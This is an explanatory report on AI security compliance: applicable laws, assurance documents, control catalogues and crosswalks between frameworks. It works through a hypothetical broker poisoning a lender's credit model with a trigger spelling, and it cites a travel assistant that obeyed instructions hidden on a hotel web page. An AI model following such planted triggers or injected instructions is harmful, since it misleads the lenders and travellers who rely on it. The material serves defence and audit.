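The United States had no general federal law on the security of AI systems as of early December 2026, but older laws still apply to AI. A hospital must protect patients' electronic records under the health privacy law HIPAA, whether the records are in a database or a chatbot's logs. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, most non-bank lenders must either monitor their systems continuously or commission a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. The Commission can also take action against a company that makes deceptive claims about its security. Federal agencies must apply NIST's security controls to their own systems, including those that contain AI.

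Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places the most extensive duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also follow that framework, but the law doesn't set a required level of protection. An inspector can therefore more easily fault a developer for breaking its commitments than for committing to little. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at the largest developers, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

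NIST's AI guidance is voluntary for private companies unless they accept it in a contract, but it can still matter in court. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. A compliance officer there therefore has a legal reason to keep records of how the company follows the profile.

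Members of Congress have proposed federal regulation of frontier models, but none of those proposals is law. An auditor can use them to warn a client about rules that may be coming, but should leave them out of any list of findings.

### What the assurance documents prove

Where the law is vague, companies often offer other documents as reassurance.

| Document | Who checks | What it can show | What it leaves open |
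|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of alignment with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | The company has a structure for its AI risk work | Whether the statement is true |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | A working management system exists within a stated scope | How well any one model resists attack |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | Public answers to a standard questionnaire | Whether the answers are accurate |
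| STAR for AI, Level 2 | A certification body, for the ISO part | The questionnaire and the certificate together | How well any one model resists attack |

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and offers no certificate for it. The framework covers security along with other qualities such as fairness and privacy. One item under its Measure function is to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. An auditor can ask for that evaluation by name, which is more useful than asking whether the company "uses the framework". But each company chooses its own tests and the level of risk it will tolerate, so two companies' evaluations may have little in common.

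For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certification body first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether staff do what the documents describe. It normally returns every year and renews the certificate every three years. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out. An auditor who receives a certificate should ask for that statement and read the certificate's scope. A certificate whose scope is "customer service chatbots" doesn't cover the same company's credit model.

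CEN and CENELEC seem to take a similar view of AI management systems, which appear only in an annex of recommendations in their draft cybersecurity standard. Good management makes it more likely that someone notices an attack and has the authority to act, but it isn't a measurement of the model.

The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in October 2025 with two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix, and the Alliance publishes the answers in a registry. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither level requires anyone to test the system by attacking it. The registry is useful because an auditor can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question. Publication also gives companies a reason to answer carefully, since a false public answer can lead to a deception claim.

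### Data poisoning, from the law to the evidence

Suppose a lender trains a model to score loan applicants, using 400,000 past loans, some of them from brokers. One broker, wanting its future clients approved, marks some defaulted loans as repaid and spells the employer's name in an unusual way in each one. The model learns to associate this spelling with safe borrowers. The broker then uses the spelling in new applications.

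Scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the lender will need measures against this "where appropriate". It can hardly argue that they are inappropriate when outsiders supply part of the data. The five verbs in Article 15 then become five sets of questions. The measures below are examples and don't come from the draft standard:

| Duty | What the lender might do | What an inspector could ask for |
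|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Check each broker's repayment records against bank statements | A list of data sources with dates, and the log of rejected records |
| Detect | Look for groups of loans with unusually good repayment in each broker's data | Past alerts, with the name of whoever reviewed them |
| Respond | Suspend the model and return to the previous version | Written authority to do so, and a record of the last rehearsal |
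| Resolve | Remove the broker's records and retrain | Test results from before and after the retraining |
| Control | Limit the share of training data from any one broker | The setting that enforces the limit, and any exceptions |

ETSI's standard has firmer wording for some of these requests. Under it, developers shall keep an inventory of their assets, check and clean their data, and document where training data from public sources came from. The last provision doesn't cover the brokers' private data, so an inspector who wants the same history for that data has to rely on the inventory or on the AI Act's documentation rules.

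Records of this kind show that the measures exist. To find out whether they work, the lender has to attack its own model. It could alter 2,000 records (0.5 per cent) in a copy of the data, in the way the broker did. It then trains one model on this copy with its defences off and another with them on, and gives both 1,000 applications that they ought to refuse, all with the unusual spelling. Suppose the unprotected model approves 310 of them and the protected one approves 25, which is within the limit of 30 that the lender set beforehand.

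The inspector needs all three numbers. Without the 310, the 25 might only mean that the attack was too weak to work on any model. The limit of 30 needs a dated record to show that the lender chose it before seeing the result. The inspector should also ask what happens at 4,000 altered records, since the broker could alter more than 2,000.

Reading through a sample of the data is a poor substitute for such a test. If 0.5 per cent of the records are poisoned and the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one is:

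0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

So the inspector would find no poisoned records in more than one case in five. Checking 600 records lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but only if the inspector recognises a poisoned record on sight, which is hard because a wrong repayment status looks much like any other entry.

The results also go out of date. If the lender retrains its model every month, by June a January report describes a model it no longer uses. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) provides a method for this problem, and CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* describes it as aimed at systems that change over time. Even without adopting this method, the lender could rerun the poisoning test after each retraining and store the result with the model's version number.

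The inspector may be the first outsider to see this evidence, because the AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, assess their own conformity. The Act does require test reports to be dated and signed by the people responsible, so the inspector can see whom to question.

### Whether compliance evidence is worth having

Security engineers often complain that compliance evidence shows how well a company keeps records but little about how well it resists attack. SolarWinds held its certificates throughout the break-in. Fraunhofer FOKUS's checklist for Article 15 includes yes-or-no items such as whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness tests. The lender could tick that box even after approving all 1,000 bad applications. A fixed list of tests also helps attackers, who can read it and try something else. CEN and CENELEC state that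 their draft does not guarantee protection against every attack.

The usual reply is that without such evidence nobody outside the firm can check anything. A borrower can't inspect the training data, and a regulator who arrives after an attack can't reconstruct what happened from memory. If the lender never recorded which broker each loan came from, even good engineers can't remove the poisoned records. Written evidence also lets a regulator treat two lenders alike instead of favoring the more persuasive one.

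The reply is right about why records are necessary, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they are insufficient. Much depends on which records a regulator accepts. A policy on data poisoning is weak evidence, because writing one takes an afternoon. A log of rejected data records is better, since it shows that a control is running. A poisoning test run by the lender is stronger still, and one run by independent testers who choose their own attack is the strongest of the four. With an independent test of that kind, there is little difference between evidence of compliance and evidence that the system resists attack.

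The present rules are weakest on that point. ETSI only recommends independent testers, and the AI Act's preamble accepts internal testing even for models with systemic risk. But independent testers are expensive, a small provider may not find any with the right skills, and giving strangers access to a training pipeline creates its own risk. A regulator could get much of the benefit more cheaply by choosing the attack and watching the company's own engineers carry it out. The lender, for example, wouldn't know in advance which spelling the inspector would pick.

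## Turning a role into a list of controls

An inspector who examines the lender's credit model will ask about particular controls, such as the limit on how much training data may come from one broker. Someone at the lender must first pick those controls from catalogues written for every kind of organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue contains 247 controls, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

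Published guidance narrows such catalogues in four ways:

- CoSAI and Google tag each control with the roles it suits.
- The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate instructions for each role.
- NIST is preparing overlays for particular uses of AI.
- NIST is also drafting a guide that sets priorities by purpose.

Input validation means checking text and data before a model acts on them. It appears in the first three, so it is a convenient control to follow. The travel company also needed it, among other controls, when its assistant carried out instructions hidden on a hotel's web page.

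### Tags in CoSAI's Risk Map

The Risk Map's table of controls has one row per control, and each row lists which of the eight personas own that control. CoSAI also lists personas on risks, but those are the people who suffer if things go wrong. Someone who wants a list of things to do therefore needs the personas listed on the controls.

The current table has 35 controls. Counting the tags gives these totals:

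| Persona | Controls with its tag |
|---|---|
| Application Developer | 20 |
| Agentic Platform and Framework Providers | 17 |
| AI Platform Provider | 16 |
| AI Model Serving | 15 |
| AI System Governance | 11 |
| Model Provider | 9 |
| Data Provider | 9 |
| AI System Users | 5 |

The totals add up to 102 because 31 of the 35 controls have more than one tag. Incident response has all eight tags. The other four controls (internal policies and education, product governance, risk governance, and threat detection) have a single owner, AI System Governance.

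The filter works well for an organisation with one persona. A company that only sells data is left with 9 of the 35 controls. The travel company is an Application Developer and also needs AI System Governance, which leaves it with 28. The bank that fine-tunes a model and runs it on its own servers has six personas, which together cover all 35 controls, so the filter removes none.

Persona tags also don't show what kind of system a control applies to. A hospital that buys a triage tool has the personas AI System Users and AI System Governance, which give it 13 controls. Four of them apply only to AI agents, so the hospital can drop those if its tool isn't an agent. To identify them, it has to check the column that lists the parts of a system each control protects.

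Some tags give odd results. Vulnerability management, the continual testing of live systems for weaknesses, is tagged only for AI System Governance and AI System Users. Taken literally, these tags make the hospital's risk committee and a nurse who types symptoms into the triage tool responsible for this testing, but not the company that built the tool. A reader who gets such a result should check the control's description before accepting the tag.

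### One control's record

The row for input validation contains these entries, in plain words:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Block or restrict hostile queries to AI models |
| Owners | AI Platform Provider; AI Model Serving; Agentic Platform and Framework Providers; Application Developer |
| Where it applies | The points where an application, an agent or the software coordinating an agent receives input |
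| Risks it reduces | Prompt injection and four others, including poisoning of the documents a model searches |
| Stage | Runtime, when people are using the system |
| What it protects | Integrity, confidentiality and safety |
| Attacker's position | Outside the organisation, querying through an API, or an ordinary user |

The record also links to ATLAS and the OWASP list. To use the record, the travel company first checks the control's owners and finds Application Developer among them, so it has work to do. It then checks where the control applies and sees that the hotel page's text enters through the agent's input. Finally, it confirms that prompt injection is among the risks. The record describes the control in only one line, so the company still has to decide what to filter, how strictly, and how to tell whether the filter works.

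Other records are less complete. CoSAI's *metadata mappings* describes an analysis of eight controls. The number with an entry for the stage has since grown to 14, which leaves 21 blank. Filtering the table for "runtime" returns 13 controls but omits threat detection and incident response, although both take place mainly while a system is running. For now it is safer to filter by persona and read the rest of each row.

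According to CoSAI, its governing board co-chair Omar Santos has set out a four-phase process for applying the Risk Map, from a risk assessment for each persona to building the controls into how teams develop and run software.

### Google's "Who can implement"

The Risk Map's list of controls is based on Google's. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced the donation in September of that year. The Risk Map includes all 24 controls on Google's *Controls* page, a few under longer names, and CoSAI has added 11 more, such as limits on how long an agent may keep calling tools.

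Google still uses only two roles, the model creator and the model consumer. Under each control is a line headed "Who can implement":

- Three controls are for creators only, and all three concern training data.
- Six are for consumers only, including limits on an agent's permissions.
- Fifteen are for both. For four of these, the consumer has to act only if it stores models.

A creator therefore has 18 controls and a consumer has 21, or 17 if it rents its model over the internet. Neither role rules out many controls. But the condition "if storing models" is useful because any engineer can check whether the company has a model file on its servers without interpreting a job title or a definition.

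"Can implement" is also weaker than CoSAI's idea of ownership. Google's page shows that both creators and consumers can attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but not that either has agreed to do so.

The two lists differ on input validation. Google's includes model creators, but CoSAI's doesn't tag the Model Provider. CoSAI's choice is defensible, since a company that trains a model and publishes the weights never sees the queries sent to other people's copies. A company that also answers queries has the AI Model Serving persona, so it gets the control through that persona. But a developer who looked only under "Model Provider" would miss the control.

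The two lists also differ on threat detection. Google says both roles can implement it, while CoSAI tags it only for AI System Governance. An engineer at the travel company who filtered the Risk Map for "Application Developer" would see nothing about detecting attacks. Comparing the two lists takes a few minutes and catches such gaps.

### Separate instructions in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance gives every role the same controls and varies the instructions. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix came out in June 2026. It has 18 domains, from audit to the management of laptops and phones, and Bregkou mentions that its spreadsheet has a column for ownership. Under control AIS-09, on input validation, organisations must check, filter, change or block input that could be hostile, faulty or otherwise unwanted. The work this involves depends on the role:

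- Model provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover training data, input to the model and requests through its API. The threats they mention include data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. They suggest testing how well the model withstands hostile input.
- Application provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover what users type, login data and the application's own APIs. They recommend building automatic checks into the process that tests and releases the software.
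- AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) mostly concern the supplier. The customer assesses how well the supplier checks input, connects the product to its own systems securely, and confirms that the arrangement meets its own rules.

These differences are more informative than a tag. A hospital learns from the Risk Map's entry only that input validation isn't among its controls, but it learns from the Alliance's guidelines to ask the maker of the triage tool how the checks work.

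The travel company would find less help in the passage for its role. The passage's examples of hostile input are both old attacks on ordinary websites. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, and in SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a form. The passage doesn't mention prompt injection, and the inputs it covers are what the user types, login data and the company's own APIs, which don't include a hotel's web page.

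The company can close the gap only if it also reads the instructions that all providers share. These cover every source of input, including data feeds, and refer to OWASP's LLM list. Their six points are to set the scope, assign responsibilities, write down the procedures, review them at least once a year, train staff, and test the checks. These points don't apply to customers unless a passage says so.

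Much of each role's document is this shared text, which appears twice under many controls. For the control on independent assessments, model providers and application providers get identical instructions, while the customer has to get the supplier's audit report and look for gaps that affect its own use. A reader with several roles can save time by reading the shared text once and then only the passages that differ.

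Bregkou describes four steps for using the matrix:

1. Scope: list the AI systems that need protection.
2. Select: choose the controls that apply to the role and the systems.
3. Implement: follow the guidelines for that role.
4. Assess: answer the accompanying questionnaire, which has 320 questions.

The second step is the hardest for a small organisation, since a role alone rarely reduces 247 controls to a number it can manage.

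### Scaling the list by risk

The Alliance has a second filter for this purpose, which sorts systems by how much harm they could do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst that could happen if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The assessor scores four factors and multiplies them:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

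Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without a person's approval. Permission covers what the system can read, change or run, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from a single failure. On the published scale, 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high.

Suppose the travel company gives its assistant a 2 for criticality, because staff could take bookings by phone, and a 2 for impact. It scores 3 for autonomy, since the assistant sends emails by itself, and 3 for permission, since it can open passport records:

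2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36

The company then requires approval for emails to new addresses and removes the access to passports. Autonomy and permission each fall to 2:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Two modest changes cut the score by more than half. The method's main strength is that it shows a team which change to the system would reduce the risk most. The Alliance also advises keeping the four separate scores, since two systems with the same total can be dangerous in different ways. It recommends scoring again when a contract comes up for renewal or the system changes.

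Low-risk systems need a basic set of controls, medium-risk systems need most of the matrix, and high-risk systems need every relevant control. In the Alliance's example, a company applies 150 controls to a medium-risk system and all of them, more than 240 at the time, to a high-risk one. The Alliance doesn't list the 150, but it asks companies to record why they left a control out of a medium- or high-risk system, and an auditor can check that record.

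The scoring needs to be fixed before anyone relies on it. The Alliance describes a five-point scale but shows only three values. Its sample agent, which can change access rules on live systems, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The paper gives their product as 48, but it is 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The paper also gives no cut-off between the tiers.

Multiplication can also hide serious risks. The Alliance classes a system that recommends medication doses as high-risk and a shop's chatbot that issues refunds as medium-risk. Under the Alliance's descriptions of the factors, the dosing system could plausibly score 3 each for criticality and impact, 2 for permission because it reads patients' data, and 1 for autonomy because a doctor decides, for a total of 18. The chatbot, with a 2 for every factor, gets 16. The totals are almost equal, though a mistake by the dosing system could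 kill a patient and a mistake by the chatbot costs a refund. A company should therefore consider the worst case first and use the multiplication only to compare ways of reducing the risk.

The tiers don't replace a legal classification either. The Alliance's examples of medium risk include a tool that screens job applicants' CVs, but such tools are generally high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

### NIST's overlays by use

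NIST starts from a catalogue that has nothing to do with AI in particular. SP 800-53 contains security and privacy controls for any information system, and NIST has grouped them into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An overlay changes a baseline to suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, lists five planned use cases:

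- Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM.
- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates things such as when a machine will fail.
- Using a single AI agent.
- Using several agents together.
- Security controls for AI developers.

The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The scope has not changed, so the overlays will still cover ordinary systems such as a tool that sorts CVs. NIST did not change its earlier documents. The new abbreviation can confuse people who know SP 800-53, where "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity, as in SI-10, the control for input validation.

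NIST has not yet published any of the five overlays, even as a full draft. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release an overview and the predictive overlay for comment by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, updated in October, still offers only the outline.

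The outline does show how an overlay will work. NIST takes the attacks in its own classification, finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them, and marks those that an organisation should already have. It then adapts all the selected controls to the use case. The outline works through 11 sample controls, of which five are already in the moderate baseline and six are additions. NIST leaves all 11 requirements unchanged but adds notes on AI to each. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model.

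The insurer whose competitor might copy its pricing model through queries could use two of the samples, real-time monitoring and preventing exfiltration. Real-time monitoring is in the moderate baseline, so the insurer may already have it. The new note adds watching for queries outside the model's normal pattern, which could mean that someone is extracting information about the model. Preventing exfiltration is one of the six additions, and it would require the insurer to test whether an attacker can extract the model or its training data through normal use.

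The outline gives little guidance on input validation. It only lists the relevant control, SI-10, without notes, among 48 further controls that NIST proposes to include. The travel company has even less guidance, because its assistant falls under the generative and single-agent overlays, which have no text.

### The moderate baseline that the overlays assume

NIST assumes that every organisation using an overlay has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains well over 200 controls on subjects such as passwords, backups and staff training. An overlay may also list an enhancement, which strengthens a control, without listing the control itself. For example, the enhancement on preventing exfiltration builds on a control that requires the organisation to monitor and control traffic at the edge of its network.

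The assumption keeps overlays short and suits federal agencies, which have to apply NIST's baselines anyway, but it works much less well for a new company with 12 employees. If that company adopted only the six additions in the outline, it would analyse threats to its model but might have no backups. NIST has asked for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has, and intends to revisit the assumption.

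NIST calls the overlays a starting point that organisations are not required to use. The outline's references may need updating, because each sample control refers to attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition of NIST's classification, and NIST is now taking comments on the next edition. Anyone who copies those codes into a spreadsheet should note the edition beside them.

### Priorities by purpose in the Cyber AI Profile

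The last of the four approaches also comes from NIST. It is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, meaning a version adapted to one community or subject. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas:

- Secure: protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses. One example, which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes from the draft, is AI that balances the load on a power grid.
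- Defend: using AI to improve the organisation's own security work, for example to sort alerts.
- Thwart: withstanding attackers who use AI.

The draft proposes priorities in each area for the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. For example, the outcome of managing permissions well would mean three different jobs at the travel company. Under Secure, someone limits what the assistant's account can open. Under Defend, someone decides whether the tool that sorts alerts may also block accounts. Under Thwart, the help desk stops accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity for password resets, because an attacker can imitate a voice with AI. A team that could fund only one of these this year would use the priorities to choose.

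The Thwart area makes the profile useful even to a company that has no AI systems, for which nearly all of the Risk Map would be irrelevant. But dividing the work into three areas doesn't reduce it much. Cuthill says in NIST's announcement of the draft that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three. The profile also lists outcomes rather than controls, so a team that has set its priorities still needs a catalogue of controls to act on them.

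The version of 16 December 2025 is a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a first full public draft during the year. As of early December there is no known newer version, and the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also held a workshop on the draft in January, but there is no known public report of the changes participants requested. The priorities could therefore still change, and a company that uses them should treat them as NIST's first proposal.

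### Choosing among the four

| Approach | Narrows the list by | State in early December 2026 | Main weakness | Best choice for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags (Risk Map, Secure AI Framework) | Supply-chain role | Available; the Risk Map is still changing | Removes little for organisations with several roles | A company that needs a first list this week |
| Instructions per role and risk tiers (AI Controls Matrix) | Role, then possible harm | Version 1.1 available | Long, with much repeated text; the tiers have no cut-offs | An organisation that needs a full catalogue, or suppliers' answers to compare |
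| Overlays (NIST SP 800-53) | How the organisation uses AI | One outline | Assumes the moderate baseline | An organisation that already follows SP 800-53, once the overlays exist |
| Priorities (Cyber AI Profile) | Purpose | Preliminary draft | Outcomes instead of controls | Executives deciding what to pay for first |

The approaches combine well because each narrows the list by a different criterion. The travel company could start with the Risk Map's 28 controls, read the Alliance's instructions for the ones it doesn't understand, and use the risk tiers to decide how thorough to be. It has little reason to wait for NIST's overlays. A federal agency has more reason to wait, because it already has the moderate baseline and can add the overlays to it when they appear.

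### Writing the list

An entry in a catalogue is usually too broad to give to one person. "Input validation" becomes a usable control only when someone has written down what to do, who does it and what record it leaves. For the travel company, that one entry might turn into four lines:

| Specific control | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text that a human reader couldn't see from web pages before the assistant reads them | Software developers | A test page with hidden text, and a record of what reached the model |
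| Block pages that contain instructions addressed to an AI system | Security architect sets the rule; IT operations runs it | The filter's settings and a log of blocked pages |
| Raise an alert when the assistant emails an unknown address after reading an outside page | Security operations | The detection rule and the date of its last test |
| Ask the model's developer how the model performs against hidden instructions | Compliance officer | The developer's test results, with the model's version number |

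The third line is, strictly speaking, a form of threat detection, which has its own entry in the Risk Map, but it belongs in the list because some hidden instructions will get past any filter. Each line should also include its catalogue entry and the version, so that someone can find the affected lines when the publisher changes the entry.

### Common errors

The most damaging error is to adopt the AI controls and skip the ordinary ones. If the travel company filters every web page but lets six employees share the password to the assistant's mail account, an attacker could get in with that password instead of using prompt injection. The risk of this error depends on the catalogue. The AI Controls Matrix includes the ordinary controls, because 17 of its 18 domains come from the Alliance's matrix for cloud services. The Risk Map has no entry for backups or for closing the accounts of people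 who leave, and NIST's overlays will rely on such controls already being in place. Companies rarely have to start from nothing, though, because OWASP's *General controls* points out that they can extend many existing measures to AI, such as policies, risk analyses and inventories of the services they use.

When several personas are tagged on the same control, it is safest to assume that each owns part of the work, rather than that one organisation owns it all, until they agree otherwise in writing. In the Risk Map, four personas share input validation. If the company that runs the model blocks known attack phrases, the travel company still has to deal with the web pages its assistant reads, because only the travel company knows which pages those are.

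The third error is to stop at the organisation's role. None of the four approaches assigns a control to a particular employee. The Alliance's shared instructions mention teams such as security, data science and development, but the company must decide which team does what. CoSAI tags threat detection as AI System Governance, but at most companies security operations analysts would do this work, not the risk committee. As with a RACI matrix, the company should check that each person named in the finished list has the access the work requires.

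## Linking one framework to another

The travel company has a filter that blocks web pages containing instructions addressed to an AI system. The filter could count towards at least four documents: control SI-10 in SP 800-53, control AIS-09 in the AI Controls Matrix, the Risk Map's entry on input validation, and OWASP's entry on prompt injection. If the company keeps a separate list for each document, it will describe the filter four times, and the descriptions will eventually become inconsistent. Keeping one list of the company's own controls, with a column for each framework, is easier and lets one setting and one log serve as evidence for all four.

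Overlapping frameworks sometimes require different amounts of the same thing. Suppose a customer's contract requires the company to keep the assistant's logs for 90 days, and a standard requires a year. Keeping them for a year satisfies both. But if a privacy rule also requires the company to delete travellers' messages after six months, no single retention period satisfies all three. Someone with authority has to find another solution, such as deleting the messages after six months and keeping the rest of the log, if the standard allows it.

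To fill in the columns, the company will probably look for a crosswalk, a table that links the items of one framework to those of another. Crosswalks save a lot of reading, but many contain only pairs of codes. A pair could mean that two requirements are the same, that one is a small part of the other, or just that both relate to passwords.

### Five ways two requirements can relate

NIST has a vocabulary for describing links more exactly. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, also called IR 8477, define five relationships taken from set theory. The examples here are invented:

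| Relationship of A to B | Requirement A | Requirement B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: the same content | Two people must approve any copy of the weights | Nobody may copy the weights without two people's approval |
| Subset: B contains all of A and more | Encrypt the weights | Encrypt the weights and the training data |
| Superset: A contains all of B and more | Test the model for prompt injection and data leaks | Test the model for prompt injection |
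| Intersecting: some overlap, but each has content of its own | Limit queries per account and log refusals | Limit queries per account and verify each customer's identity |
| No relationship: no overlap | Record where training data came from | Require approval before an agent sends email |

A link between two controls may hold in only one direction. For example, a company that meets a rule to encrypt both the model weights and the training data also meets a rule to encrypt the weights, but encrypting only the weights doesn't meet the first rule.

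Each link also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (based on wording), semantic (based on meaning) or functional (based on what happens when someone carries out the requirement). The choice of rationale can change the result. Suppose two documents require a provider to "prevent data poisoning", but one uses the AI Act's definition and the other uses the one in the draft European cybersecurity standard. The requirements are equal in wording, but the first is a subset of the second in meaning because the draft standard's definition also covers tampering with documents that the model retrieves.

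Set theory works best for similar items, such as the controls in two catalogues. For items that differ more, Scarfone and colleagues use the relationship "supports", with three optional refinements:

- Example of: filtering web pages is one way of validating input, but there are others.
- Integral to: a list of who may open the weights is a necessary part of restricting access to them.
- Precedes: a company needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can scan them all for weaknesses.

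They also have a label, "contrary", for requirements that contradict each other, as the rules on logs did.

None of these labels fits a link between an attack and a control very well. Prompt injection, for example, can't be a subset of a filter. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out some types of link, including some that involve threats and countermeasures. A plain verb such as "prevents", "limits" or "detects" is more useful for linking a control to an attack.

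### Why links cannot be chained

A company may find one crosswalk from framework A to framework B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. It is tempting to join the two. Suppose the three frameworks consist of 20 specific measures, numbered 1 to 20:

- A contains measures 1 to 10.
- B contains measures 6 to 15.
- C contains measures 11 to 20.

Framework B has ten measures. It shares five with framework A and the other five with framework C, but A and C share none. A company that has carried out all of A has therefore done half of B and none of C.

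If A and C each contain enough of B's measures, they must have some of those measures in common. If A contains a share *a* of B's measures and C contains a share *c*, then at least *a* + *c* − 1 of B's measures appear in both. In the example, this minimum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so A and C may have none of B's measures in common. With shares of 0.8 and 0.7, it would be 0.5, so at least half of B's measures would appear in both. This minimum can't be calculated from a pair of codes alone, because the pair doesn't include the shares.

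If the crosswalks include relationship types, some chains do hold in theory:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | A and C are equal |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Subset | A and C share at least the content of B |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersecting | Intersecting | Nothing |

If one item is linked as "equal" to a second, and the second as "equal" to a third, the first and third may still not be equal, for example if one link compares wording and the other compares results. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, describe NIST's public catalogue of links, which has a tool for joining them. They treat the joined links as a starting point for analysis, not as authoritative. Even when a joined link is "equal", an organisation that carries out one item may not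 comply with the other.

For example, requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171 links to control CM-8 in SP 800-53, which links to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. Joining these links narrows the search to four outcomes, but someone still has to read all four.

### Linking through a hub

Linking 25 frameworks directly to one another takes 300 crosswalks (25 × 24 ÷ 2), while linking each of them to one shared list takes only 25. OWASP's OpenCRE, the platform behind the taxonomy presented at MOSAIC's founding, uses a shared list of common requirements. It links each requirement to sections of various standards and can find gaps between standards. According to Klein Breteler's *Improving OpenCRE*, the requirements form a hierarchy, so a narrow rule and a broad guide can each be linked at a suitable level. The SANS Institute notes that the links also appear in the reference sections of the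 OWASP AI Exchange.

The drawback is that the hub connects one standard to another through a chain of links. An example from Software Improvement Group (2023), a consultancy, connects the topic "Restrict XML parsing", the broader topic "Input & output protection", and control SI-10 in SP 800-53. XML is a text format for structured data, and a program that parses it unsafely can expose files on a server. MITRE's SAFE-AI report links SI-10 to indirect prompt injection. Each link is sensible, but a reader looking for a defence against hidden instructions who followed them all would arrive at XML parsing. Restricting the travel company's XML parser would not stop its assistant from obeying the hotel's web page.

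A hub therefore helps readers find material but is weak evidence of coverage. OpenCRE's software also has settings for language models, so anyone who relies on a particular link should ask whether a person has checked it.

### Links that look like full coverage

NIST's crosswalk from its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001 lists the related clauses of the standard beside each item of the framework, but gives no relationship type or reason for the links. The clause numbers refer to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a user should check them against the published standard.

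The row on security shows how little a bare link can prove. NIST links Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, to seven items in the ISO draft:

- data for developing and enhancing the system;
- AI roles and responsibilities;
- alignment with other policies;
- the process for assessing the system's impact;
- objectives for responsible development;
- documentation of design and development;
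- objectives for responsible use.

Judging by their titles, none of the seven items is a security test. The item on verification and validation looks closest to one, but NIST links it to the neighbouring rows on reliability and safety, not to the row on security. A company could produce documents for all seven items without anyone having attacked the model.

The crosswalk also has labelling errors. In one row, B.2.2 has the title "Customers", though elsewhere B.2.2 is "AI policy" and "Customers" is B.10.4. In another, B.3.2 has the title "Management review inputs", which elsewhere belongs to clause 9.3.2. A reader might notice the errors from the titles, but a spreadsheet that imports only the codes will reproduce them.

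The crosswalk is still useful to a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it shows which existing documents to open first. Keller and colleagues point out that using such links can help an organisation work towards compliance with a document but doesn't demonstrate compliance.

### Controls that stop only part of an attack

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links attacks to the controls in SP 800-53. It divides an AI system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, it describes the concern in prose, lists the relevant controls for each element, and gives a related ATLAS identifier. It covers 40 threats and 100 controls.

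The table's most useful column describes the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For indirect prompt injection, the table lists six controls, all on the platform: least privilege, log review, restrictions on who may change the system, protection against malicious code, monitoring, and input validation. It also includes a warning that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be". Hostile text can come from any source the organisation doesn't control, and some of it won't look malicious.

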